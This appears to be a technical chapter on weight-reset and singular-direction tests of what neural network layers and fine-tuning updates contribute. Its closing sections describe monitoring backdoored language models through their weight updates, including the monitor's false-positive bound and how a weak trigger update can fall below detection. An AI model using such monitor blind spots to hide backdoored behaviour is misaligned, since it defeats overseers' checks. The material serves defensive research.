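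|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 32.8 | 33.8 | 36.0 | 41.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 31.7 | 32.4 | 35.8 | 41.5 |

On average, deeper networks depended less on any one block, but some blocks still mattered much more than others. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the standard deviation across blocks was 5.4 percentage points.

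On CIFAR-10, the networks without these blocks were nearly as accurate as the full ones. On ImageNet, removing the blocks lowered accuracy considerably, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that even untrained random blocks help there. Their results support this for the two deeper networks, but ResNet-50 did better without the blocks than with untrained ones.

### Layers that moved far but could go back

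Zhang and colleagues measured how far each layer moved from initialization in two ways: the typical change per weight (the Frobenius norm of ΔW divided by the square root of the number of weights) and the largest change in any single weight. In the MNIST network, neither had an obvious relation to how well the layer tolerated a reset, although critical layers should have moved further than robust ones if distance measured how much a layer's training mattered.

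The mismatch between how far a layer moved and how much resetting it mattered was clearest in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Some weights in its upper layers had changed a lot, yet resetting those layers did little harm. However, the typical change per weight in the same layers was small, so by that measure the robust layers had moved less. One weight can change a lot while the matrix as a whole barely moves. In the running example, a single weight could move by 0.5, 16 times its initial standard deviation, and d_F would be only 1.6%.

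In ResNet-50 without weight decay or batch normalization, the critical layers had moved slightly further than the others. So distance was at best a weak guide to function in these networks. Layers are also hard to compare because neither measure is relative to the size of the initial weights. A typical change of 0.003 is about 10% of a typical initial weight in the running example, but only about 1% in a layer with 16 inputs.

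Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, repeated the test on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, resetting one convolution at a time instead of a whole block. Most resets had little effect, but one convolution in the second stage was critical. The spectral norm of ΔW did not distinguish critical from robust convolutions, and the singular values of the weights looked similar in a critical and a robust one. Ranking layers by their leading singular value is therefore risky, at least without dividing by the initial norm.

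### Module criticality

A full reset is a crude test because a layer might need only a tenth of its update or nearly all of it. Chatterji and colleagues therefore measure how far a module (a single convolutional or linear layer) can move back towards its initial weights, and how much random noise it tolerates there. They replace its weights by

W_0 + αΔW + noise,

where α runs from 0 (initial weights) to 1 (trained weights) and each noise entry has standard deviation σ. The other layers keep their trained weights. The module's criticality is

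μ = min α²‖ΔW‖_F² / σ²,

where the minimum is over all pairs of α and σ between 0 and 1 that keep the network's average training error at or below a chosen limit ε. A low value means that the module can move most of the way back and still tolerate considerable noise.

Take two layers shaped like the running example, each with an accumulated update of Frobenius norm 16, or a d_F of 50%. Suppose a search over α and σ finds these best pairs:

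| Layer | α | σ | α‖ΔW‖_F/σ | Criticality μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.02 | 80 | 6,400 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.005 | 2,880 | 8.3 million |

Both layers have moved the same distance, but layer B is about 1,300 times as critical. It needs nine times as much of its update (a factor of 81) and tolerates a quarter of the noise (a factor of 16). If training error stays below the limit with a layer at α = 0, that layer's criticality is zero however far it has moved.

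Even when a layer needs its update, its criticality still includes drift. Suppose ΔW contains a feature of strength 1 and perpendicular noise of norm 8. The noise raises the squared Frobenius norm of ΔW from 1 to 65, so if α and σ are unchanged, the layer looks 65 times as critical.

Chatterji and colleagues add up the criticality of all modules and relate the total to test error through a generalization bound (an upper limit on test error that holds with high probability). For m training examples, it has the form

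test error ≤ ε + √((μ/4 + log(m/δ) + smaller terms) / (m − 1)),

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. The proof uses a slightly different total, with all modules perturbed at once, and assumes that moving the weights back and adding noise doesn't lower test error.

The bound guarantees nothing for their networks. The lowest total they measured on CIFAR-10 was 170,000, for ResNet-34. With 50,000 training images, that makes the square root about 0.92, and adding their error limit of 0.1 brings the bound above 100%.

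Criticality is more useful for ranking networks. In the published CIFAR-10 results for nine networks, the network with lower criticality also had the smaller gap between training and test error in 28 of 36 pairs. Many of those were easy comparisons between a fully connected and a convolutional network. Among the seven convolutional networks, criticality ordered 14 of 21 pairs correctly, while squared distance from initialization ordered only 10 correctly, about as many as expected from guessing.

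### Fine-tuned models and memorized examples

Resetting a layer of a fine-tuned model to the base model's weights tests only what fine-tuning added to that layer. If performance barely drops, the new task may still depend heavily on features the layer already had.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, applied the test to networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs and then chest X-rays. The pattern of critical layers resembled that of networks trained from scratch, except that the final classifier also became critical, which is unsurprising because the new task needed a new classifier.

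They also extended module criticality by following the path the weights took during training as well as the straight line back to W_0. They scaled the noise to the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix and found that the best checkpoint was a better starting point than the final one. Layers nearer the output were generally more sensitive, which fits the view that early layers hold general features and later ones adapt to the task. The exception was the first convolution, where resetting the weights also seriously hurt performance.

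Average accuracy can hide learning that matters only for a few inputs. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the training images wrong labels and measured accuracy separately on the correctly labelled and mislabelled images. Putting the last few layers back to their initial weights had little effect on accuracy for the mislabelled images, although many researchers had expected those layers to memorize the wrong labels. The layers that mattered for the mislabelled images varied between architectures and were similar to those that mattered for the correctly labelled ones.

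The networks gave the assigned wrong label to fewer than 20% of the mislabelled images until the 30th epoch. Maini and colleagues could still rewind individual layers to earlier checkpoints without losing the memorized labels, so the later changes to those layers weren't needed for memorization.

They then reset one layer to its initial weights and retrained only that layer, on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network again gave almost all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the layer had been retrained without those images. The other layers must already have contained the information needed to produce those labels.

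This inference works only when the memorized labels return. If they don't, the layer may have stored them, or retraining may have found a different solution. On MNIST, retraining the fifth layer brought back over 70% of the wrong labels at one point, but fewer than 10% remained at the end.

The size of the gradients also didn't show which layers were needed to remember the mislabelled images. These images made up a tenth of the data but contributed about as much to the size of the gradient as all the others together, and this was true throughout the network. Resetting a layer couldn't locate the memory of a mislabelled image either, because the memory was in a few channels scattered over several layers. Maini and colleagues could change the prediction for such an image by switching off about five channels on average, compared with 16 for a correctly labelled one.

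### Translation and language models

Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, applied a simpler form of criticality to Transformers that translate English into German or French. These models have an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. For each component, Wang and Tu looked for the smallest α that kept the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) within 0.5 points of the original. They also measured how much performance fell when they set the component's output to zero.

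Both tests ranked the decoder's self-attention layers as least important and its feed-forward layers as most important. The results were similar for different random seeds and model sizes. Training on more data reduced the number of unimportant components, while using more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) increased it.

The two tests gave different results for the decoder's lowest feed-forward layers. The model performed poorly with these layers at or near their initial weights, but recovered once they had moved about 30% of the way to their trained weights. A full reset would make these layers look critical, although the model needs only a small part of their update.

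Wang and Tu found that a component's importance emerged during training. They could identify most of the important components after three or four epochs, but not at initialization. This is a good reason to repeat the test at several checkpoints instead of trusting a ranking from the start of training.

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, used resets to find which weights were keeping Pythia language models from learning a capability. Dong first trained the models on text that lacked what they needed to learn it. After enough of this training, they could no longer learn it, even though their validation loss had kept falling smoothly. Re-initializing only the query and key weights, which set how much attention each token gets, restored the ability to learn it in all six runs. Re-initializing the value weights, which determine what attention passes on, restored it in none.

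An accumulated update can therefore affect what a model can learn next, and accuracy immediately after a reset does not measure this effect. The evidence comes from a few runs in a single-author preprint, on models with at most 410 million parameters.

### When the reset weights have the wrong norm

Resetting a layer changes its norm as well as its direction. In the running example with a weight decay coefficient of 1, gradient noise and decay reduce the Frobenius norm from 32 to 12.5, so resetting the layer makes its typical output about 2.6 times as large. If no normalization layer corrects this, accuracy may fall even if the layer had learned nothing, because later layers receive unusually large inputs.

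A norm-matched reset uses

W_0 · ‖W_t‖_F / ‖W_0‖_F

in place of W_0. In this example, that means multiplying the initial weights by 0.39. The reverse control is also useful: keep the trained weights but rescale them to the initial norm. If this does as much damage as the ordinary reset, the norm alone could explain the drop.

Matching the Frobenius norm doesn't always match the size of the output. With the earlier rank-one update of strength 1, an input of length 32 along the update's leading direction produces an output of length 45, compared with 32 under the initial weights, although the two matrices have nearly the same Frobenius norm. It is therefore safer to rescale W_0 so that its typical output on real inputs has the same length as that of the trained weights.

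Batch normalization causes a related problem because, at test time, it uses averages collected during training, which no longer fit the outputs of a reset layer. We should recompute these averages on training inputs, with all the weights fixed, before measuring accuracy.

### When residual connections hide the damage

A residual block can look unimportant because most of the signal bypasses it. Suppose a block adds a vector one tenth as long as its input. If a reset replaces that vector with an unrelated one of equal length, the block's output changes by only about 14% of the input's length. Zhang and colleagues found that many residual blocks could tolerate even re-randomization, but the final classifier could not.

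Resetting several blocks together tests whether they matter as a group. Twenty unrelated changes of 14% add up to about 63%, which later layers are much less likely to tolerate. Zhang and colleagues reset all the residual blocks in each stage except the first. ResNet-18 tolerated this fairly well, but deeper ResNets did not, even though they tolerated most resets of individual blocks.

Fully connected networks, which had no residual connections, showed the same problem. In an MNIST network with five hidden layers, resetting all the layers above the first together was harmful, although resetting any one of them alone did little harm. Resetting alternate layers was much less harmful, so about half the layers could be reset together. Wang and Tu found that they could switch off three or four unimportant components of a translation model together without harm, but not many more.

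Resetting a group of layers together can hurt performance because the layers share a function or because many small, unrelated errors accumulate. To distinguish these explanations, we can compare groups of the same size whose resets change the final hidden representation by similar amounts. If resetting one pair of layers hurts performance much more than resetting the other pairs, each layer in that pair may be able to compensate when only the other is reset.

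### When later layers depend on particular weights

Resetting a layer can harm the network even if the layer hadn't learned a feature. For example, re-randomizing an upper layer of the MNIST network ruined its performance because the network depended on that layer's particular random weights, not on what the layer learned in training.

Drift can create the same dependence on the current weights. In the running example, 100,000 steps of pure noise and weight decay leave W_t almost perpendicular to W_0, so the two matrices produce almost perpendicular outputs for typical inputs. If later layers adapted to the changing weights, resetting the layer to W_0 would give them inputs almost unrelated to those they had adapted to, and accuracy would probably collapse even though the layer had only drifted.

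Rewinding over a shorter interval reduces this problem. In equilibrium, weights 1,000 steps apart have a cosine similarity of about 0.97, so a large drop in performance from such a short rewind is better evidence that something important changed.

Brief retraining can help with longer intervals. We reset the layer to its initial weights, freeze it, and retrain only the later layers. If accuracy quickly returns, the later layers probably needed to adjust to different inputs, and the reset layer's own training was not essential. Maini and colleagues' procedure instead retrains the reset layer and freezes the rest, which tests whether the other layers hold enough information to restore the behaviour.

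The amount of retraining matters because later layers may learn the missing feature themselves. We should therefore plot accuracy throughout retraining and give an unmodified copy of the network the same extra steps. Wang and Tu used such a control when they reset a group of unimportant components and trained the whole English–German model for another 20,000 steps. Its BLEU score rose from 27.56 to 27.70, compared with 27.53 for the copy trained further without a reset.

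For another comparison, we can shuffle the trained layer's hidden units. This keeps every feature the layer has learned but sends it to the wrong place in the next layer, so accuracy should collapse immediately. We then retrain the later layers as we did after the reset. If accuracy recovers with the shuffled layer but not with the reset one, the layer's training probably produced features that the later layers could not quickly replace.

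## Testing what the leading directions do in fine-tuned language models

For a fine-tuned language model, the base model takes the place of initialization, and we can test the leading directions of ΔW by editing the weights. Keeping or removing a single direction is a finer test than resetting a layer, which removes the layer's whole update. Researchers have recently applied such tests to models trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems, and keeping one direction per weight matrix often reproduced the trained accuracy. It is less clear what these models gained from training, because supplying the first few words of an answer can have nearly the same effect on the base model.

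### Sufficiency, necessity and content

| Test | What we compute | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only | Behaviour with weights W_0 + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ | The direction is sufficient for the new behaviour |
| Remove only | Behaviour with weights W_t − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ | The new behaviour depends on the direction |
| Read out | Which tokens u₁ favours, and which inputs contain v₁ | What the direction responds to and writes |

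Keep-only and remove-only tests can lead to different conclusions about whether a direction matters. Suppose fine-tuning adds two directions, either of which is enough to produce the same behavior. Keeping only one reproduces the behavior, but removing only one leaves it intact. If the model needs both directions, removing either one eliminates the behavior, and keeping only one doesn't reproduce it.

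As with Xu's removal experiments, a fair control has to match the size of the change, which here means removing enough lower directions that their squared singular values add up to the leading direction's.

The readout works best for matrices that write to the residual stream, the running sum to which a Transformer's layers add their outputs. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns this sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying u₁ by the unembedding shows which tokens' scores would rise if u₁ were added to the stream and later layers left it unchanged. Flipping the signs of both u₁ and v₁ gives the same update, so we also need v₁ · h on real inputs to know whether the update raises or lowers those scores.

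### Keeping one direction after reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model samples answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied the keep-only test to models trained this way, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They kept only the first singular direction of ΔW in each weight matrix, scaled it up to the norm of the full update and added it to the base model. Each matrix therefore receives a rank-one update, and the model as a whole receives as many directions as it has updated matrices.

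The benchmarks ranged from grade-school math (GSM8K) to competition math (AIME). On average, the edited models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. The finding also held for a Qwen3-4B model that learned Kuhn poker by playing against itself. The fully trained model won 65% of its games against another language model, and the edited version won 62%.

The 99.17% figure is a ratio of accuracies, not the share of the gain that the direction recovers. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured 73.9% on the MATH benchmark for the base model Qwen3-8B-Base and 88.5% after reinforcement learning. By Cai and colleagues' measure, that base model would score 84% with no update. For this model, a score of 99.17% would correspond to about 95% of the gain.

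### How rescaling changes the claim

The enlargement matters more. Cai and colleagues match the "L2 norm" of the full update, which must mean the Frobenius norm, because ΔW and its first piece already have the same spectral norm. Suppose the accumulated update in the running example contains a feature of strength 2 and noise of norm 8. Its Frobenius norm is about 8.2, so matching it makes the first direction about four times as strong as training did.

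In a model trained with DAPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the component along the first direction had 19.3% of the update's norm, or roughly 4% of its squared norm, so the test enlarged it about fivefold. The test therefore shows that moving the weights much further along this direction than training did can produce the trained accuracy, but not that the direction's small share of the original update accounts for the gain.

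Cai and colleagues also varied the strength of the first direction. Performance rose quickly, peaked when the direction had about 70% of the full update's norm, and then levelled off. After training, the direction had only 19.3% of that norm, well below the peak. Reporting accuracy for both the unscaled and the rescaled direction would show how much the rescaling contributes.

They then tested other directions one at a time. The first worked best, but several others with large singular values also improved reasoning substantially. The first direction may therefore be sufficient without being necessary, and a remove-only test would help check this.

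Rescaling also complicates the comparison with other kinds of training. The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In distillation, a model learns from another model's outputs, and in the on-policy version it learns from feedback on its own outputs. The enlargement is the inverse of the first direction's share of the norm.

| Training | Average update norm | Enlargement | Relative accuracy, first direction | Relative accuracy, half of directions |
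|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 5.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Preference optimization (DPO) | 0.79 | 8.8 | 62% | 88% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 9.6 | 56% | 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 13 | 2.5% | 12% |
| Ordinary distillation | 21.24 | 7.9 | 1.5% | 3.5% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that the gain is far more concentrated after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. But the supervised model with one direction did much worse than its base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, would have done, so the enlarged direction must have damaged abilities the base model already had. Models with larger update norms have lower relative accuracy, so update size could explain much of the difference.

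With 90% of its directions kept, the supervised model reached only 47% of its trained accuracy. In a square random matrix, the smallest tenth of the singular values accounts for about 0.1% of the squared norm, so losing these directions seems unlikely to have caused the drop. The procedure may have changed something else, such as weights outside the matrices it decomposed.

Rounding can account for most of the singular values of a very small reinforcement-learning update, as seen earlier in the OLMo 2 models. This experiment would therefore benefit from a rounding baseline as well as the usual noise baselines.

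### Growth along a straight line

If the leading direction u₁ grows steadily, early checkpoints should predict later ones. Cai and colleagues tested this with partial least squares, a regression that combines the entries of u₁ at each checkpoint into one number that best tracks accuracy. The average R² (the share of the variation in accuracy that the fit explains) was 0.914.

This is weak evidence of linear growth because the regression uses thousands of entries of u₁ to fit relatively few accuracies. The same fit would have an R² of about 0.99 even if u₁ were an independent random vector with 4,096 entries at each of 50 checkpoints. The regression also relates the direction to accuracy, not to the number of training steps.

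Predicting updates beyond the fitted checkpoints is a better test. Cai and colleagues used the first 40% of a DAPO run on Qwen3-8B-Base to predict the final rank-one updates. The model with these predicted updates averaged 53.31% over six benchmarks, compared with 53.38% for full training and 46.30% for the checkpoint at 40%. With two other algorithms, the predicted models scored about two percentage points below full training. As described, the method divides each checkpoint's accuracy by the fully trained model's, so it requires the final accuracy in advance.

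Wei and colleagues examined growth over time more directly. They trained three Qwen models on MATH for 500 steps and built a trajectory matrix with rows W_t − W_0 for each weight matrix. They then measured how far the weights had moved along the trajectory matrix's first direction at each step. A straight line fitted this movement with an R² above 0.98 for most weight matrices. Both papers call their result rank one, but the first direction of the trajectory matrix is not the first singular direction of ΔW.

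A free random walk produces values almost as high. Its movement along the first direction of this matrix follows a quarter of a sine wave, rising quickly at first and flattening towards the end. A straight line fits that curve with an R² of 0.96, and the first direction holds 81% of the squared movement. The measured values are higher, as we would expect with a steady push, but the high R² alone is weaker evidence of such a push than it seems.

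The extrapolated models are more convincing. Wei and colleagues fitted a line to the first 15% or 20% of training, extended it, and tested the predicted weights without further training. The table gives accuracy on MATH. Raw extrapolation extends a line through two checkpoints without singular value decomposition.

| Model | Base | Full training | Rank-one extrapolation | Raw extrapolation | Training used |
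|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 70.4% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 87.2% | 20% |

These runs contained a consistent and useful direction of change, because the early movement of a random walk would not predict a better model. Raw extrapolation, which keeps every direction, also recovers most of the gain, so the result depends mainly on the weights moving in a fairly straight line. Wei and colleagues suggest that the rank-one version does slightly better because it removes noise, which fits the small differences in the table.

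Steady growth also means that someone watching for new features may see reasoning improve without a sudden jump in the update.

### What an opening word can do

The base model may already have had most of the ability that these tests attribute to the leading direction. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, left the weights of Olmo-3-7B unchanged and started each answer with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the same as after training.

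They then had one Olmo model write the opening and another continue it. The opening here was everything up to the first blank line plus the next two tokens.

| Opening written by | Base model continues | Trained model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.417 | 0.437 |
| Trained model | 0.777 | 0.751 |

The base model did about as well as the trained one when it continued the trained model's opening; the difference of 0.026 is not much larger than the standard errors of about 0.015. The trained model lost almost all its advantage when it continued the base model's opening. On this benchmark, then, training helped mainly by changing how answers began. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65.

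Response length doesn't explain the effect. Some other openings led to answers about twice as long as the "Okay" answers, but accuracy was lower than the base model's with no supplied opening. The word after the blank line also mattered. With five randomly chosen tokens in place of "Okay", accuracy was between 33% and 47%.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to the base model's training data, from which it had learned to reason step by step after the word "Okay". In a late stage of training, "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. The researchers repeated a shortened version of that stage with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. Starting an answer with "Chicken" then gave a score of 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% without the replacement.

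The explanation is less complete on harder competition problems:

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with "Okay" opening | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 23 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% |

On AIME 2024, the opening recovered only about half the gain, so reinforcement learning seems to have done more there than change the model's first word. Wang and colleagues also found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B. They mainly compared models that went straight from base training to reinforcement learning, and they note that longer pipelines may add other abilities.

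The gain from reinforcement learning also depended on the prompt. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo model trained for the paper scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with the prompt from its training but 54.3% with a different one. Supplying the opening raised the lower score to 92.4%. A benchmark that always uses the training prompt could therefore make the learned change look more general than it was. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Shao and colleagues in which even random rewards improved reasoning in some models, by making behaviors from earlier training more common.

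Cai and colleagues found that a base model came close to full performance when it continued from the first 20 tokens of the rank-one model's answer. "Alright" and "Let" at the start of an answer were among the tokens that most distinguished their trained models. The keep-only results may therefore reflect leading directions that encourage a useful opening, after which the base model reasons with features it already had.

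A simple control would be to start the answers of the base model, the rank-one model and the trained model with the same words. If all three then perform alike, the direction mainly affects how answers start. If the rank-one model still beats the base model, the direction also changes something later in the answer.

### What the directions write

Wang and colleagues looked for the opening in the weights of Olmo-3-7B after their own reinforcement-learning run. They used adapters that limited each ΔW to rank 64, so the low rank was partly a design choice. In the last feed-forward output matrix, the two leading directions held 55.9% of the update's squared Frobenius norm. Both favoured variants of "Okay" and paragraph breaks, so removing only the first would probably leave the second still favouring the same opening. Such redundancy can make a test that only removes directions misleading.

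Wang and colleagues ranked the directions by the average of (σᵢ vᵢ · h)², where h is the input at the point where the model begins to answer, because singular values alone don't show which directions act there. A direction with a modest singular value ranks high if inputs at that point have a large component along its vᵢ. In the later layers, the two highest-ranked directions favoured "Okay" and related tokens. In the earliest layers, they gave apparently unrelated words, perhaps because many later layers still transform their output.

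They also built an update solely to produce this opening, changing only the last feed-forward output matrix until the base model chose the opening with probability 0.95 on ten maths prompts. To limit side effects, they penalized changes to the matrix's output on ordinary text. Accuracy was nearly as high as when they supplied the opening, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 0.04% on web text. This is better evidence than the token readout alone because the experiment changed the supposed content directly and reproduced much of the gain.

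### Monitoring a model through its weight update

Leading directions can also help detect unusual inputs when we don't have the fine-tuning data. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, applied this to models with backdoors, meaning hidden triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests. Their method works as follows:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, for the attention output matrix and the feed-forward output matrix in every layer.
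2. Keep the first 20 left singular vectors of each difference.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each vector.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

Across nine backdoor setups, the monitor flagged 93–100% of the responses to triggered prompts the first time they appeared. It flagged fewer than 1% of normal inputs. The fine-tuning methods included low-rank adapters, full fine-tuning and poisoned reinforcement learning from human feedback.

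The monitor was less consistent on three models that had supposedly unlearned a topic. It detected between 36.21% and 95.42% of questions about that topic, depending on the model.

After n − 1 normal inputs, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum, so with t directions the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 monitored directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 normal inputs. The real rate can be much lower because one unusual input often falls outside several ranges at once. The bound assumes that new inputs resemble the earlier ones.

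The method doesn't rely on the first direction because the informative one can rank lower. In one model backdoored through poisoned human feedback, the direction that cleanly separated triggered from untriggered prompts was the twelfth in the attention output matrix of one layer. Principal component analysis of the activations failed to separate the two groups when only ten triggered prompts were available.

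These detection results show that the leading directions respond to what fine-tuning changed, but they don't show that any one direction causes the behaviour. Running the same monitor with random directions would show how much choosing the leading directions helps detection.

### Using the spectrum to choose what to test

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to audit three released instruction-tuned models: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The directions suggested several apparent priorities in fine-tuning, including maths problems, emoji, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The researchers then confirmed some of the behaviour directly, such as spontaneous step-by-step reasoning and emoji use. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so they also searched it for matching examples.

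We can use the spectrum to choose which directions to test, then look for evidence in the model's behaviour and the data. For each promising direction, we can find the inputs with the largest component along v and the tokens that u promotes most, and use them to predict a behaviour. We then check whether the fine-tuned model shows that behaviour more often than the base model, and whether removing the direction reduces it more than an equally large change elsewhere.

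An audit that finds nothing suspicious in the top 20 directions can't rule out a hidden trigger, because the trigger may need only a weak update. In the running example, with noise of norm 8 in ΔW, a direction of strength 0.2 is below the detection threshold of 0.25 and produces no outlier. If an input of length 32 lies along that direction, the update still adds a vector of length 6.4, a fifth as long as the layer's original output.
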